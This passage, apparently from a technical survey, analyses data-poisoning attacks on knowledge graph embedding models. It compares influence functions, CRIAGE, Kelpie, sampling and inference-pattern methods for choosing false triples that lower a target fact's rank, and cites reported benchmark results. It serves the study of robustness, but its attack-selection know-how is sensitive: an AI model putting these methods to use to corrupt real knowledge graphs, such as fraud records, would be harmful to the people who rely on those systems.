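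The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H that is large enough to make every eigenvalue positive. With a damping of 0.3, a curvature of −0.1 becomes 0.2 and the steps converge. But damping also changes the quantity being estimated. A curvature of 0.5 becomes 0.8, and its inverse drops from 2 to 1.25.

### Comparing gradients or triples

If the attacker replaces H with the identity matrix, the influence function becomes the dot product of two gradients. A triple supports the target if training on either one would move the shared vectors in similar directions, and works against it if the directions are opposed. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this similarity in three ways, using the dot product, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and the distance between them.

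They also tried a simpler method that needs no gradients. DistMult scores a triple by summing a list of products, and this method uses the unsummed products as the triple's feature vector. For the target, (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), the vector is (2, 4). For (Karl, works_with, Joe) it is (2, 2), and its cosine with the target's vector is 0.95. For (Karl, works_with, Bob) it is (−1, −1), and the cosine is −0.95.

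Feature similarity is based on the assumption that triples with similar feature vectors probably influenced each other during training. That is reasonable for recorded triples, but a candidate addition has not yet influenced anything. A feature vector also doesn't measure how strongly a new triple would influence the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied all these measures to recorded triples and built their additions from the most influential triple.

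The table gives their timings for each method, in seconds, to select one triple for each of 100 targets with DistMult.

| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity (distance or cosine) | 0.06–0.07 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Benefit score of Zhang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Gradient similarity | 7.4–9.5 | 109–141 |
| Influence functions | 4,752 | 4,750 |

These times are for ranking triples already in the neighbourhood to choose one to delete, so they don't measure how long a search of millions of additions would take. Influence functions took about 48 seconds per target, nearly all of it to calculate the vector v, which the attacker does only once regardless of the number of candidates. Gradient similarity spends most of its time calculating a gradient for every triple. If each gradient took one millisecond, 3.44 million candidates would take almost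 an hour per target, and the extra 48 seconds would hardly matter. The large gap in the table therefore applies only to short lists of candidates.

### Retraining a single entity

The fifth method retrains only one vector. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as part of Kelpie, a tool that looks for the recorded facts behind a prediction. Its estimator works for additions as well as deletions, although Kelpie was not designed as an attack.

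For the fraud example, the procedure would create a copy of Karl with a new random vector and train that vector on Karl's recorded triples plus the false ones, keeping all other vectors and parameters frozen. It would then train a second copy on Karl's recorded triples alone. The estimated effect is the difference between Joe's ranks for the two copies. Rossi and colleagues found this more reliable than comparing the first copy with the original Karl, because the short training itself causes small changes unrelated to the added facts.

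On FB15k-237, this means training one vector instead of 14,742, on about 38 triples for an average entity instead of 272,115. The method needs no Hessian or first-order approximation, and it can test several facts about Karl at once. It still assumes that every other entity's vector stays fixed, so it misses any effect that reaches Karl and Joe through a third entity.

Each candidate requires a short training run. Even at one second per run, 3.44 million candidates would take 40 days. To limit the number of runs, Kelpie considers only the 20 most promising recorded facts about an entity and tests additions by copying such facts to other entities. Kondylakis reran the experiments and obtained similar results (*Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*).

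### How well the estimates match retraining

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their estimate on two small graphs, Nations (14 entities, 56 relations and 1,592 training triples) and Kinship (104 entities, 26 relations and 4,006 training triples). For each of ten random targets, they drew 200 random triples that shared the target's object, added them one at a time, and retrained the model each time. They then compared the ranking of the triples by true effect with their ranking by each estimate. The table shows the average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

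| Candidates ranked by | Nations | Kinship |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current score for them | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row shows that the plausibility the model assigns to a false triple barely predicts how much damage adding it would do, so plausibility can't serve as a shortcut. CRIAGE comes close to the full influence function, although it allows only one vector to change. Kendall's τ, a second measure, was 0.84 for CRIAGE on Nations, which means CRIAGE ordered about 92% of all candidate pairs correctly.

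The second row is harder to reconcile with later work. Dropping the Hessian ruined the estimate on Nations, yet Bhardwaj and colleagues found that gradient similarity chose deletions about as well as influence functions on WN18RR and FB15k-237. They concluded that the heavy computation of the Hessian was unnecessary. Damping could also explain their result. If the constant added to the Hessian's diagonal is large compared with the curvature, the damped Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the two methods rank triples in nearly the same order. In that case the experiment would not show whether an accurate Hessian helps.

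### From small graphs to benchmarks

Nations and Kinship are much denser than the benchmarks. The average entity appears in about 227 training triples in Nations and 77 in Kinship, but in only 38 in FB15k-237 and 4 in WN18RR. The fidelity test also used vectors of 10 numbers, compared with 200 in most benchmark models.

This matters for CRIAGE because H is a sum of terms, one for each training example that involves the object, and each term describes curvature in a single direction. The terms are close to zero for examples that the model classifies confidently. In 10 dimensions, 227 recorded triples give plenty of information about every direction, but 4 triples in 200 dimensions may leave much of H close to zero, in which case its inverse depends on tiny, unreliable numbers.

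Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported that H could be inverted in practice. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the published code on their own ConvE models, it stopped with a singular-matrix error. They thought different training settings might fix the problem but saw no systematic way to choose them.

CRIAGE did run on their DistMult models, but it performed much worse than its correlations on small graphs would suggest. The researchers deleted one neighbouring triple for each of their 100 targets. On WN18RR, random deletions lowered MRR from 1.00 to 0.87, CRIAGE's choices lowered it to 0.73, and choosing by the cosine of feature vectors lowered it to 0.25. CRIAGE's formula assumes binary cross-entropy, which these models did not use, so the researchers repeated the test with that loss. MRR was then 0.67 with CRIAGE's choices and 0.12 with the cosine's.

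These are deletions, but the estimate is probably no better at ranking additions, because the same formula, with the sign reversed, is used for both and ranked both equally well on the small graphs. More likely, the fidelity measured on Nations and Kinship does not carry over to sparse graphs with long vectors.

The other estimates also failed in some cases. On WN18RR with DistMult, MRR was 0.88 after deletions chosen by the benefit score and 0.89 after those chosen by the dot product of feature vectors, so neither beat random choice. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested that the dot product favours triples with large vectors over relevant ones. The benefit score may have the same weakness, because under DistMult it is also a dot product. With ConvE, even the cosine of feature vectors did worse than random deletion (an MRR of 0.87 against 0.82), while the cosine of gradients lowered MRR to 0.20.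 ConvE puts the subject and relation through several layers before it combines them with the object, and the similarity of the resulting feature vectors seems to be a poor predictor of influence.

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, compared three of the estimators on a ComplEx model of FB15k-237, again with deletions. They chose 50 test facts that the model ranked first. After retraining without the triple selected by CRIAGE, 48 were still first, compared with 40 for the benefit score and 39 for Kelpie limited to a single fact. The benefit score and Kelpie are effectively tied, and CRIAGE is again well behind. There was no random control, but the CRIAGE result suggests that retraining alone displaced very few of these facts.

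That is surprising, because in experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, deleting a random fact near each target displaced about half of the ComplEx targets on the same graph. It is unclear why the retrained models were so much more stable in one study than in the other.

### What counts as the true effect

All the Taylor-based estimates assume that training reached a minimum and that retraining would end at a nearby one, but where it ends also depends on chance. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) separates several sources of randomness in training completion models, including the choice of synthetic negatives and the order of the triples, and measures how consistent the predictions and vectors remain. An estimate could be right about the average effect over many runs and still disagree with any single retraining. Some of the poor benchmark results may therefore reflect noisy measurements.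 However, noise cannot explain why one method consistently does much better than another on WN18RR, where random additions anywhere in the graph hardly changed the ranks.

### Several triples at once

An influence function estimates the effect of a set of triples by summing a separate estimate for each one. It therefore cannot represent triples that have an effect only in combination, such as (Karl, works_for, Acme) and (Acme, owned_by, Bob). Kelpie's method can capture interactions between several facts about Karl because it trains his vector on all of them. But it would also miss the pair above, because the second fact would change Acme's vector, which the method keeps frozen.

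Rossi and colleagues designed Kelpie for the opposite case, in which several facts support the same prediction, so it tests sets of up to four facts. Because 20 facts can form 6,195 such sets, Kelpie averages the individual effects of the facts in each set and tests the sets with the highest averages first. These averages correlate with the effects of the sets, but the set with the highest average is not always the most effective.

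In the comparison by Lonardi and colleagues, Kelpie's larger sets contained 3.92 facts on average. Deleting them left 36 of the 50 targets ranked first, only three fewer than deleting one fact per target. Either most predictions on FB15k-237 have support from more than four facts, or the search missed the sets that mattered.

Researchers have tested this kind of estimate on much larger groups of facts in work on unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of deleted data from a model without retraining it. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) made influence functions much faster to compute in two ways. They replaced the Hessian with an approximation built from gradients, and they estimated the gradients from the loss at two nearby points. For RotatE, a model that treats relations as rotations, the update after deleting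 5% of the triples in FB15k-237 took 0.48 seconds, compared with 1,508 seconds for retraining.

The estimated update comes close to retraining on ordinary test facts but reproduces only a small part of retraining's effect on the deleted triples. In an experiment that deleted a random 10% of FB15k-237, MRR on ordinary test facts fell from 0.317 to 0.281 after retraining and to 0.271 after the estimated update. For the deleted triples, retraining lowered MRR from 0.517 to 0.325, but the estimated update lowered it only to 0.488, about 15% of the true drop. On YAGO3-10, the estimated update reproduced about 21% of the drop.

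Two things could have caused this shortfall. The derivation leaves out the deleted triples' second derivatives because it assumes those triples are a small part of the graph, which is doubtful when they make up 10% of it. The approximations that save time may also be too crude even for single triples. The experiment does not separate the two causes, and an attacker who adds a handful of triples changes the graph much less. Still, the experiment shows that an estimate can match retraining on average performance and be badly wrong about the facts that the edits concern, which are the ones a targeted attacker cares about.

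### No comparison with the best possible addition

None of the studies cited here compares an estimate's first choice with the best addition found by exhaustive search. A high correlation over 200 random candidates does not show how good that choice is, because two rankings can agree almost everywhere and still differ at the top, which is the only part the attacker uses. The sample may also miss the best candidate. In Nations, a given object has 784 possible combinations of subject and relation, of which the graph already contains about 114 on average. A sample of 200 from the remaining 670 includes the best one only about 30% of the time. In Kinship, the figure is about 7.5%.

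On Nations, retraining for every candidate addition would take little more than three times as many retrainings per target as Pezeshkpour and colleagues carried out, or more if each candidate's effect were averaged over several random seeds. This would measure the damage from each estimator's first choice as a share of the greatest possible damage. On FB15k-237, retraining for every candidate would take centuries, so researchers can only compare attacks with one another and with random edits. If all of them do little damage, the model may be robust to single additions, or every estimator may have failed to select the harmful ones.

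## Does sampling, or searching among embeddings, find good additions?

Two attacks from 2019 took shortcuts in searching the possible additions. Zhang and colleagues scored only a random sample of the candidates. Pezeshkpour and colleagues searched for a harmful vector and then looked for a triple to match it. Both attacks beat random additions in the papers that introduced them, but usually did little better than random in later tests.

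### What a random sample misses

To save time, Zhang and colleagues drew a random subset of each target's candidates and added the triples with the highest benefit scores in that subset. They did not report the subset's size.

If the score is accurate, the loss from sampling is easy to calculate. A 5% sample of the 3.44 million candidates on FB15k-237 contains about 172,000 triples. It has a 5% chance of including the best candidate and a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of the best 100. On average, the best triple in a sample ranks about 5th in the full list for a 20% sample, 20th for a 5% sample, and 1,000th for a 0.1% sample, which is still in the top 0.03%.

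How much damage the attacker gives up by sampling depends on how quickly the harm falls off down the ranked list of candidates. If the best thousand candidates are about equally harmful, a tiny sample is enough, but if one false fact is far more harmful than the rest, even a 20% sample will usually miss it. Sampling is especially bad at finding additions that work only in pairs, because a 5% sample has only a 1 in 400 chance of containing both members of a given pair.

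The original sampling rate was unknown, so in their paper on instance attribution, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran their version of the attack with 5% of the candidates and again with 20%. The table shows MRR, which started at 1.00, after one addition per target. The control adds a random triple near each target.

| Model and graph | Random addition | 5% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
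| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The sample size made almost no difference. The one large gap, for TransE on WN18RR, is based on only 15 targets, the test triples that model ranked first. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison in their paper on inference patterns, with more than 1,000 targets per model and, for ConvE, samples as small as 0.1%. Across the 16 comparisons in the two papers, the larger sample did more damage in five, the smaller sample in five, and six were tied.

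### Is the sample or the score to blame?

In the attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested that sampling was the reason the attack did no better than random additions. Judging by their own results, the benefit score seems a more likely cause, but nobody has tested this directly.

Suppose each target on WN18RR had exactly one very harmful addition, which would push it from first place to second. A 20% sample would contain that addition for 20% of the targets, and a 5% sample for 5%. If selecting by the benefit score always picked that addition when it was in the sample, MRR would be 0.075 lower with the larger sample. With DistMult there was no difference. Harmful additions did exist, since the group's own methods lowered MRR to 0.89 on the same targets with the same neighbourhood rule. This suggests that the problem was the score and not the sample size. Deletions support this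 explanation, since they need no sampling and selecting them by the benefit score was still no better than chance for DistMult on WN18RR.

The score is useful in some cases. In the paper on inference patterns, the attack lowered MRR for ComplEx on WN18RR from 0.89 to 0.76, compared with 0.84 for random additions near the targets. The larger sample worked slightly better than the smaller one (0.76 against 0.79), as expected if the score is informative. Scoring all the candidates for a few hundred targets on WN18RR would be quick with DistMult and would settle the question.

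*LLMAtKGE*, a more recent paper, reports results consistent with the attribution paper's. In 2025 it ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on the same four models and two graphs, with targets that all four models had ranked first. In all eight cases, MRR after the attack was within 0.03 of MRR after random additions.

### Searching for a vector instead of a triple

Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoided searching the list of candidates. Their estimate, CRIAGE, depends on a candidate only through z′, the joint vector of its subject and relation, which is (−1, −1) for Bob and works_with. CRIAGE-Add, the version of the attack that adds facts, lets the numbers in z′ take any value. It calculates how the estimated damage changes with each number and moves z′ step by step in the direction that increases the damage. The amount of computation per step does not depend on the number of candidates.

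The search produces a vector, but the attacker needs a subject and a relation to add to the graph. The researchers therefore trained an inverter network for each model and graph. The inverter is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into another form.

1. The encoder receives a subject and a relation, each as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. It computes their joint vector exactly as the completion model does, and training leaves it unchanged.
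2. The decoder receives only the joint vector. For DistMult it begins with a linear layer, and for ConvE with a deconvolutional layer.
3. Two more linear layers then give a score to every entity and every relation, and the highest scores determine the answer.
4. Training adjusts the decoder until the answer matches the original subject and relation as often as possible.

On test pairs from WN18, the decoder recovered both the subject and the relation 89.5% of the time for DistMult and 94.2% for ConvE. On test pairs from YAGO3-10, it recovered both 96.4% of the time for DistMult and 98.0% for ConvE.

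These accuracies are for vectors that the encoder produced from real pairs, and an optimised vector will almost never match one. With the entities Karl, Bob and Joe and the relations affiliated_with and works_with, only six points in the plane correspond to a pair. If the search ends at (−3, 0.5), the nearest of them is (−1, −1), for Bob and works_with, at a distance of 2.5. In 200 dimensions the gaps are much larger. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose the signs of 200 numbers, and YAGO3-10 has only 4.56 million pairs, so nearly every combination of signs contains no pair. The decoder still returns a pair, but the estimated effect of that pair may be very different from that of the vector the search found.

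The decoder also selects the subject and the relation in separate output layers, so it can combine them badly. If a vector lies between two good pairs, such as (Bob, works_with) and (Maria, owns), the decoder could return (Bob, owns), which may be a poor choice.

### An estimate with no maximum

The continuous search has another difficulty. For a candidate that the model scores as very implausible, the estimated change in the target's score is close to zᵀH⁻¹z′, where z and z′ are the joint vectors of the target and the candidate, and H is the Hessian for the shared object. Doubling the length of z′ doubles this estimate. The paper states the search as an unconstrained problem, which has no maximum because lengthening z′ in a harmful direction always increases the estimated harm.

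The earlier CRIAGE example shows how misleading this can be. Adding a candidate with z′ = (−1, 0) lowered the target's score by 0.37, and the estimate was almost exact. The estimated drop is 5 for z′ = (−10, 0) and 50 for (−100, 0), but with the same clean loss, the true drops are about 1.5 and 1.4. The added triple's pull on the object's vector fades once the model fits the triple, but the estimate is extrapolated from the pull's initial strength.

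In practice the search has to stop somewhere, and a decoder made of linear layers responds to a very long vector mainly according to its direction, so the attack may still find useful triples. But the estimated damage at the end of the search does not reliably predict the damage the decoded triple will do, so an attacker should at least recalculate the estimate for that triple.

### Looking up the nearest real pair

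Pezeshkpour and colleagues mention maximum inner-product search as an alternative to the inverter for DistMult. It finds the stored vector whose dot product with a query vector is largest, usually without checking every stored vector. They preferred the inverter because they wanted a method that would work for several models.

The lookup suits DistMult because the dot product of a query q with the joint vector of a subject and a relation can be calculated by multiplying q elementwise by the relation's vector, then taking the dot product with the subject's vector. The attacker can therefore search the entities once for each relation, which takes 37 searches on YAGO3-10. With −H⁻¹z as q, the search finds the candidates for which the estimate's main term is most harmful. Calculating the full estimate for only the best 100 candidates for each relation would take 3,700 calculations instead of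 4.56 million, and every result would be a real subject-relation pair.

The same approach should work for ConvE, which also takes the dot product of a joint vector with the object's vector. The attacker would first have to run the network on every pair and store the results, which would take about 3.6 GB for YAGO3-10 with 200 numbers per vector. The paper doesn't compare the inverter's choice with the highest-scoring candidate on the full list, a comparison that would show how much is lost in decoding.

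### How well CRIAGE worked at first

Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one fact per target and tested three versions of the attack:

- **CRIAGE-Add** lowers the score of the target.
- **CRIAGE-FT** raises the score of a decoy, the false triple that the model ranks just below the target.
- **CRIAGE-Best** uses whichever of the two additions has the larger estimated effect.

They compared these with adding a random fact about the target's object and with an "opposite" attack, which reverses the sign of the target's joint vector and gives the result to the decoder. The table shows how many percentage points Hits@1 fell from 100% on 100 "uncertain" targets, the correctly predicted test facts with the smallest lead over their closest false competitor.

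| Addition | DistMult, YAGO3-10 | ConvE, YAGO3-10 | DistMult, WN18 | ConvE, WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.4 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Opposite | 15.9 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 11.9 |
| CRIAGE-Add | 42.0 | 38.5 | 18.8 | 12.4 |
| CRIAGE-FT | 49.5 | 42.6 | 25.5 | 20.5 |
| CRIAGE-Best | 50.7 | 45.2 | 27.3 | 21.6 |

On YAGO3-10 this is a large advantage over random additions. The advantage is smaller on WN18, where CRIAGE-Add with ConvE beat random additions by only about two points. Raising a decoy's score worked better than lowering the target's in every column. The researchers attribute this to the graph containing facts that support the target but none that support the decoy, which makes the decoy's score easier to change.

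The opposite attack's weak results suggest that the Hessian matters. For implausible candidates, the best direction for z′ is −H⁻¹z. The opposite attack uses −z, which would be the same direction if the curvature were equal in all directions. Both attacks use the same decoder, but on YAGO3-10 with DistMult, the opposite attack lowered Hits@1 by 15.9 points, while CRIAGE-Add lowered it by 42.0.

Much of the size of these effects comes from the choice of targets. When the researchers attacked all 5,000 test facts, CRIAGE-Best lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18, while random additions lowered it by about 2 points on each graph.

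Most of the added facts were absurd. CRIAGE-Add attacked (Quincy Promes, wasBornIn, Amsterdam) by adding (Gmina Krzeszyce, hasGender, Amsterdam), which makes Amsterdam the gender of a Polish district. It attacked (Brisbane Airport, isConnectedTo, Boulia Airport) with a triple that made a man a politician of Boulia Airport. Pezeshkpour and colleagues interpreted these additions as attempts to change the object's type, so that the model would no longer treat Amsterdam as a place where people are born. Such additions also required the decoder to produce pairs such as a district and hasGender, which are unlike the genuine pairs used to measure its accuracy.

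### Why later tests found no advantage

Bhardwaj's group tested CRIAGE's additions in both of its 2021 papers. The table gives MRR with no additions, with random additions near the targets, and with CRIAGE's additions.

| Test | Clean | Random | CRIAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution paper, DistMult, WN18RR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Attribution paper, DistMult, FB15k-237 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Patterns paper, DistMult, WN18RR | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
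| Patterns paper, ConvE, WN18RR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Patterns paper, ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Patterns paper, DistMult, WN18 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Patterns paper, ConvE, WN18 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

For ConvE, the attribution paper has no results because the code stopped with the singular-matrix error described earlier.

The mismatch in the loss function can't be the main reason for CRIAGE's poor results. In the attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a loss that compares all the possible answers to a query with one another, and they repeated only the deletions with the binary cross-entropy that CRIAGE assumes. But they used binary cross-entropy for all the models in the patterns paper, and CRIAGE's additions were still close to random.

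It may be the reason for the crash, though. CRIAGE ran on ConvE without an error in the patterns paper. The loss in the attribution paper depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change it. Nothing therefore keeps the probabilities in CRIAGE's formula realistic. If most of them end up near 0 or 1, the terms that make up H are close to zero and H has no usable inverse. This is only a plausible guess, because the two papers also used different regularisation and DistMult did not crash with either loss.

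The choice of graphs doesn't fully explain the different results either. The patterns paper included WN18, one of the two graphs in the original study, and there CRIAGE beat random additions by only 0.02 with DistMult and 0.01 with ConvE. But neither later paper tested YAGO3-10, where the original study found the largest effects.

The choice of target facts explains more of the difference between the studies. The original headline figures come from facts that the model had only just ranked first, which a small change in the scores can displace. The later tests used facts ranked first or in the top ten, regardless of their margin. The closest comparison in the original study is the attack on the whole WN18 test set, where CRIAGE-Add lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.938 to 0.890 and random additions lowered it to 0.926, a gap of 0.036. With ConvE, the gap was 0.024. The gaps in the later tests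 are about half as large, but the studies differ much less than the headline figures suggest.

How the neighbourhood was defined could explain some of the rest. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added facts about the target's object, and Bhardwaj's group extended the attack to the subject. Bhardwaj's group also required every edit to contain one of the target's two entities, which would exclude many of CRIAGE-FT's additions. For example, if the decoy is (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), the added fact has to be about Bob but need not mention Karl or Joe. The baseline in the later papers is called just CRIAGE, so it was probably CRIAGE-Add and not one of the stronger versions.

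The evidence suggests that CRIAGE-Add has a small advantage over random additions on typical targets and a larger one on targets that are already close to failing. Its results on YAGO3-10 will remain unexplained until somebody repeats them. *LLMAtKGE* favoured attacks that work on every type of model in its 2025 comparison, and left out CRIAGE, which it described as limited to multiplicative models.

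### Newer searches

ROAR, a later attack presented in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023), keeps the continuous search but uses no decoder. It targets systems that answer questions with several conditions, such as how to mitigate malware that targets a certain program and launches a certain kind of attack. ROAR first optimises the vectors of the entities named in the question and their neighbours, so that the system would give the answer the attacker wants. It then lists candidate facts that could link these entities to others, keeps those whose relation already connects entities of the same categories, and adds the ones that best fit the optimised vectors.

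ROAR's method is close to Zhang and colleagues', with two changes. It moves several vectors over many steps, rather than one vector once. It also ranks facts only by how well they fit the new vectors, whereas the benefit score subtracts how well they fit the old ones. ROAR could therefore give a high rank to a fact that fitted just as well before the move, even though adding it might change little.

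ROAR's added facts lowered MRR from 0.44 to 0.19 in an attack meant to make the system miss correct answers on the Freebase graph. Two earlier attacks on link prediction, adapted to the task, lowered it to 0.31 and 0.42. Xi and colleagues attributed ROAR's advantage to optimising for sampled questions instead of only for the distance between two entities. The improvement may therefore come from a better objective rather than a better search. The comparison did not include random additions.

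*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) combined sampling with continuous search in a method called PR-BCD. The method gives each possible link a probability of being added or removed, and works on one random block of links at a time. It adjusts the block's probabilities by gradient, keeps the promising links and replaces the rest with a new random selection, so the block improves as the search continues, unlike a single random sample. At the end, it draws several sets of edits from the probabilities and uses the most damaging one. On small graphs, a wide range of block sizes did about as well as searching all links at once, but block size mattered more on larger graphs.

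*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used this method on a citation graph with 169,000 nodes and a block of one million links, about 0.007% of the 14 billion possible links. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (October 2026) adapted it to graphs in which two nodes can have several links. The attacker rewires links, and each block contains a limited number of links and a limited number of nodes that each link could connect to.

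The main obstacle to such a search for additions near one target in a knowledge graph is that the gradient has to pass through retraining. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extended PR-BCD to poisoning for graph neural networks, but *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* points out that such attacks have to "unroll" the training, following the gradient back through every training step. For a DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200 numbers per vector, storing the parameters alone takes about 12 MB per step, or 12 GB for a thousand steps. The paper suggests using only a few training steps on large graphs. For embedding models, an attacker could instead use influence functions to approximate the gradient for each block, but influence estimates have proved unreliable on the benchmark graphs.

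## Can what a model has learned point to the facts to add?

In 2021, Bhardwaj's group published two ways to construct a false fact to add without searching every candidate. One uses the patterns a model has learned between relations, and the other copies the recorded fact that gives the target the most support and changes one entity in it. Both replace a choice among millions of triples with a few smaller choices among entities or relations.

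### Raising a decoy

A target's rank gets worse if its own score falls or a competitor's score rises. In the paper on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only to raise competitors' scores. For the target (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), the attacker picks one decoy with a different object, such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), and one with a different subject, such as (Maria, affiliated_with, Joe), and tries to make both score higher than the target.

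The attacker may not add a decoy itself, so the addition has to be something from which the model will infer the decoy. An inference pattern has a body (the premises) and a head (the conclusion). The decoy is the head, and the attacker adds the body. For the decoy (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), the three patterns give these additions:

- Symmetry: (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl).
- Inversion: (Bob, has_affiliate, Karl), if has_affiliate is the inverse of affiliated_with.
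- Composition: (Karl, works_for, Acme) and (Acme, owned_by, Bob).

With two decoys per target, symmetry and inversion each need two additions, and composition needs four. Composition also breaks the paper's own neighbourhood rule because of the triple about Acme and Bob.

The attacker chooses up to three things, in order: the relations in the body, the decoy's entity, and, for composition, the entity that links the two triples. For symmetry, the attacker chooses only the decoy's entity, because the body uses the target's own relation and has no linking entity.

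### Step 1: the relations

The attacker finds inverse and composed relations by doing algebra on the relation vectors. Under TransE, the vectors of a relation and its inverse should sum to zero, so the attacker takes the relation whose vector is closest to minus the target relation's vector. If a relation is composed of two others, its vector should be the sum of theirs. For example, if works_for is (0.4, 1.5), owned_by is (0.6, 0.5) and affiliated_with is (1, 2), the first two vectors sum to the third.

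For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's vector, position by position, gives roughly the object's vector. Following one relation and then another therefore corresponds to multiplying their vectors. For example, if works_for is (2, 1) and owned_by is (0.5, 2), their product is (1, 2). The attacker computes this product for every pair of relations and keeps the pair whose product is closest to the target relation's vector. By the same reasoning, the vectors of a relation and its inverse should multiply to 1 in every position.

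The rule for inverses looks wrong for DistMult. Because DistMult ignores direction, a relation that behaves like the inverse of affiliated_with would have the same vector, (1, 2), but the algebra gives (1, 0.5). The printed selection rule is also much looser than the algebra behind it. It picks the relation whose dot product with the target relation is closest to 1, but two vectors of 200 numbers that multiply to 1 in every position have a dot product of 200.

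Once a model has learned a pattern, one new instance of the pattern's body can be enough to make it infer the head. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) explains why for models that score triples by distance. In TransE, if the vectors for works_for and owned_by add up to the vector for affiliated_with, then adding affiliated_with to Karl's vector gives Bob's vector for any Karl and Bob joined by such a chain, because the condition involves only the relation vectors. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a pattern with very few instances in the graph could satisfy this kind of condition about as well as one with many.

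They also compared two groups of conclusions that rare patterns lead to: those recorded in the graph and those missing from it. In TransE and three related models, the recorded conclusions had average distances only 7% to 9% smaller. In their own model, which needs more examples before it applies a pattern everywhere, the gap was 13%. They did not test any of these models on a poisoned graph.

### Step 2: the decoy

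There are far too many possible decoys to test by retraining, so Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three heuristics.

The simplest way to choose a decoy is to take the entity ranked just below the correct answer. Their scores are close, so a small change may be enough to reverse their order, whereas the model has probably learned with confidence that an entity near the bottom of the list is wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the decoys for CRIAGE-FT in the same way.

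Another heuristic picks the entity whose vector has the largest cosine distance from the correct answer's, on the reasoning that such an entity is unlikely to occur near the target in the graph. Under DistMult, adding a fact about this entity can also lower the target's score. Joe is (2, 2) and Bob is (−1, −1), so they point in opposite directions. Training on (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) pulls Karl's vector in the direction (−1, −2), the product of the vectors for Bob and affiliated_with. The target's score rises fastest in exactly the opposite direction, (2, 4), so the addition raises the decoy's score and lowers the target's.

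The third heuristic looks for a decoy that violates the pattern. It converts the scores of the body and the head into probabilities b and h, and combines them into a soft truth score, which measures how far the statement "if the body, then the head" holds:

soft truth = b·h − b + 1 = 1 − b(1 − h)

If the body (the premise) scores 0.9 and the head (the conclusion) scores 0.1, the result is 0.09 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.19. If both score 0.9, or both score 0.1, it is 0.91. For symmetry and inversion, the attacker calculates this result for every entity and picks the entity with the lowest. This finds cases where the model rates the premise as likely and the conclusion as unlikely. The attacker expects that adding the premise will make the model draw the conclusion.

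For symmetry under DistMult, the heuristic can't find any such case. The body and the head always have the same score p, so the formula becomes p² − p + 1, which has a minimum of 0.75 at p = 0.5. The heuristic therefore picks the decoy the model is least certain about. This may be why it was the weakest of the three for DistMult on WN18RR, where it lowered MRR to 0.66, while the rank heuristic lowered it to 0.61 and cosine distance to 0.57.

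Another, more general problem is that if the model already gives the body a probability of 0.9, adding it to the graph has little effect on training, according to the CRIAGE formula.

### Step 3: the linking entity

For composition, the attacker must still choose the entity in the middle of the chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the one with the highest soft truth score, because it "satisfies the composition pattern" for the decoy. Here b is the product of the probabilities of the two added triples.

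But the decoy is fixed by this point, and so is h, so 1 − b(1 − h) is highest when b is lowest. With h at 0.1, a chain of two triples at 0.9 each scores 0.27, and a chain of two triples at 0.1 each scores 0.99. In logic, an "if … then" statement is also true when its premise is false, so the rule selects the linking entity that makes both triples look least plausible.

*Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022), a doctoral thesis, develops both attacks further, and the additions it lists for FB15k-237 fit this reading. To attack the fact that Mila Kunis is female, the method added that she acted in a film called Autism and that Autism has its headquarters in a city called Male. Implausible triples move vectors further than plausible ones, so the rule doesn't necessarily harm the attack, but it doesn't select the chain that best supports the decoy.

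### What the split saves and what it discards

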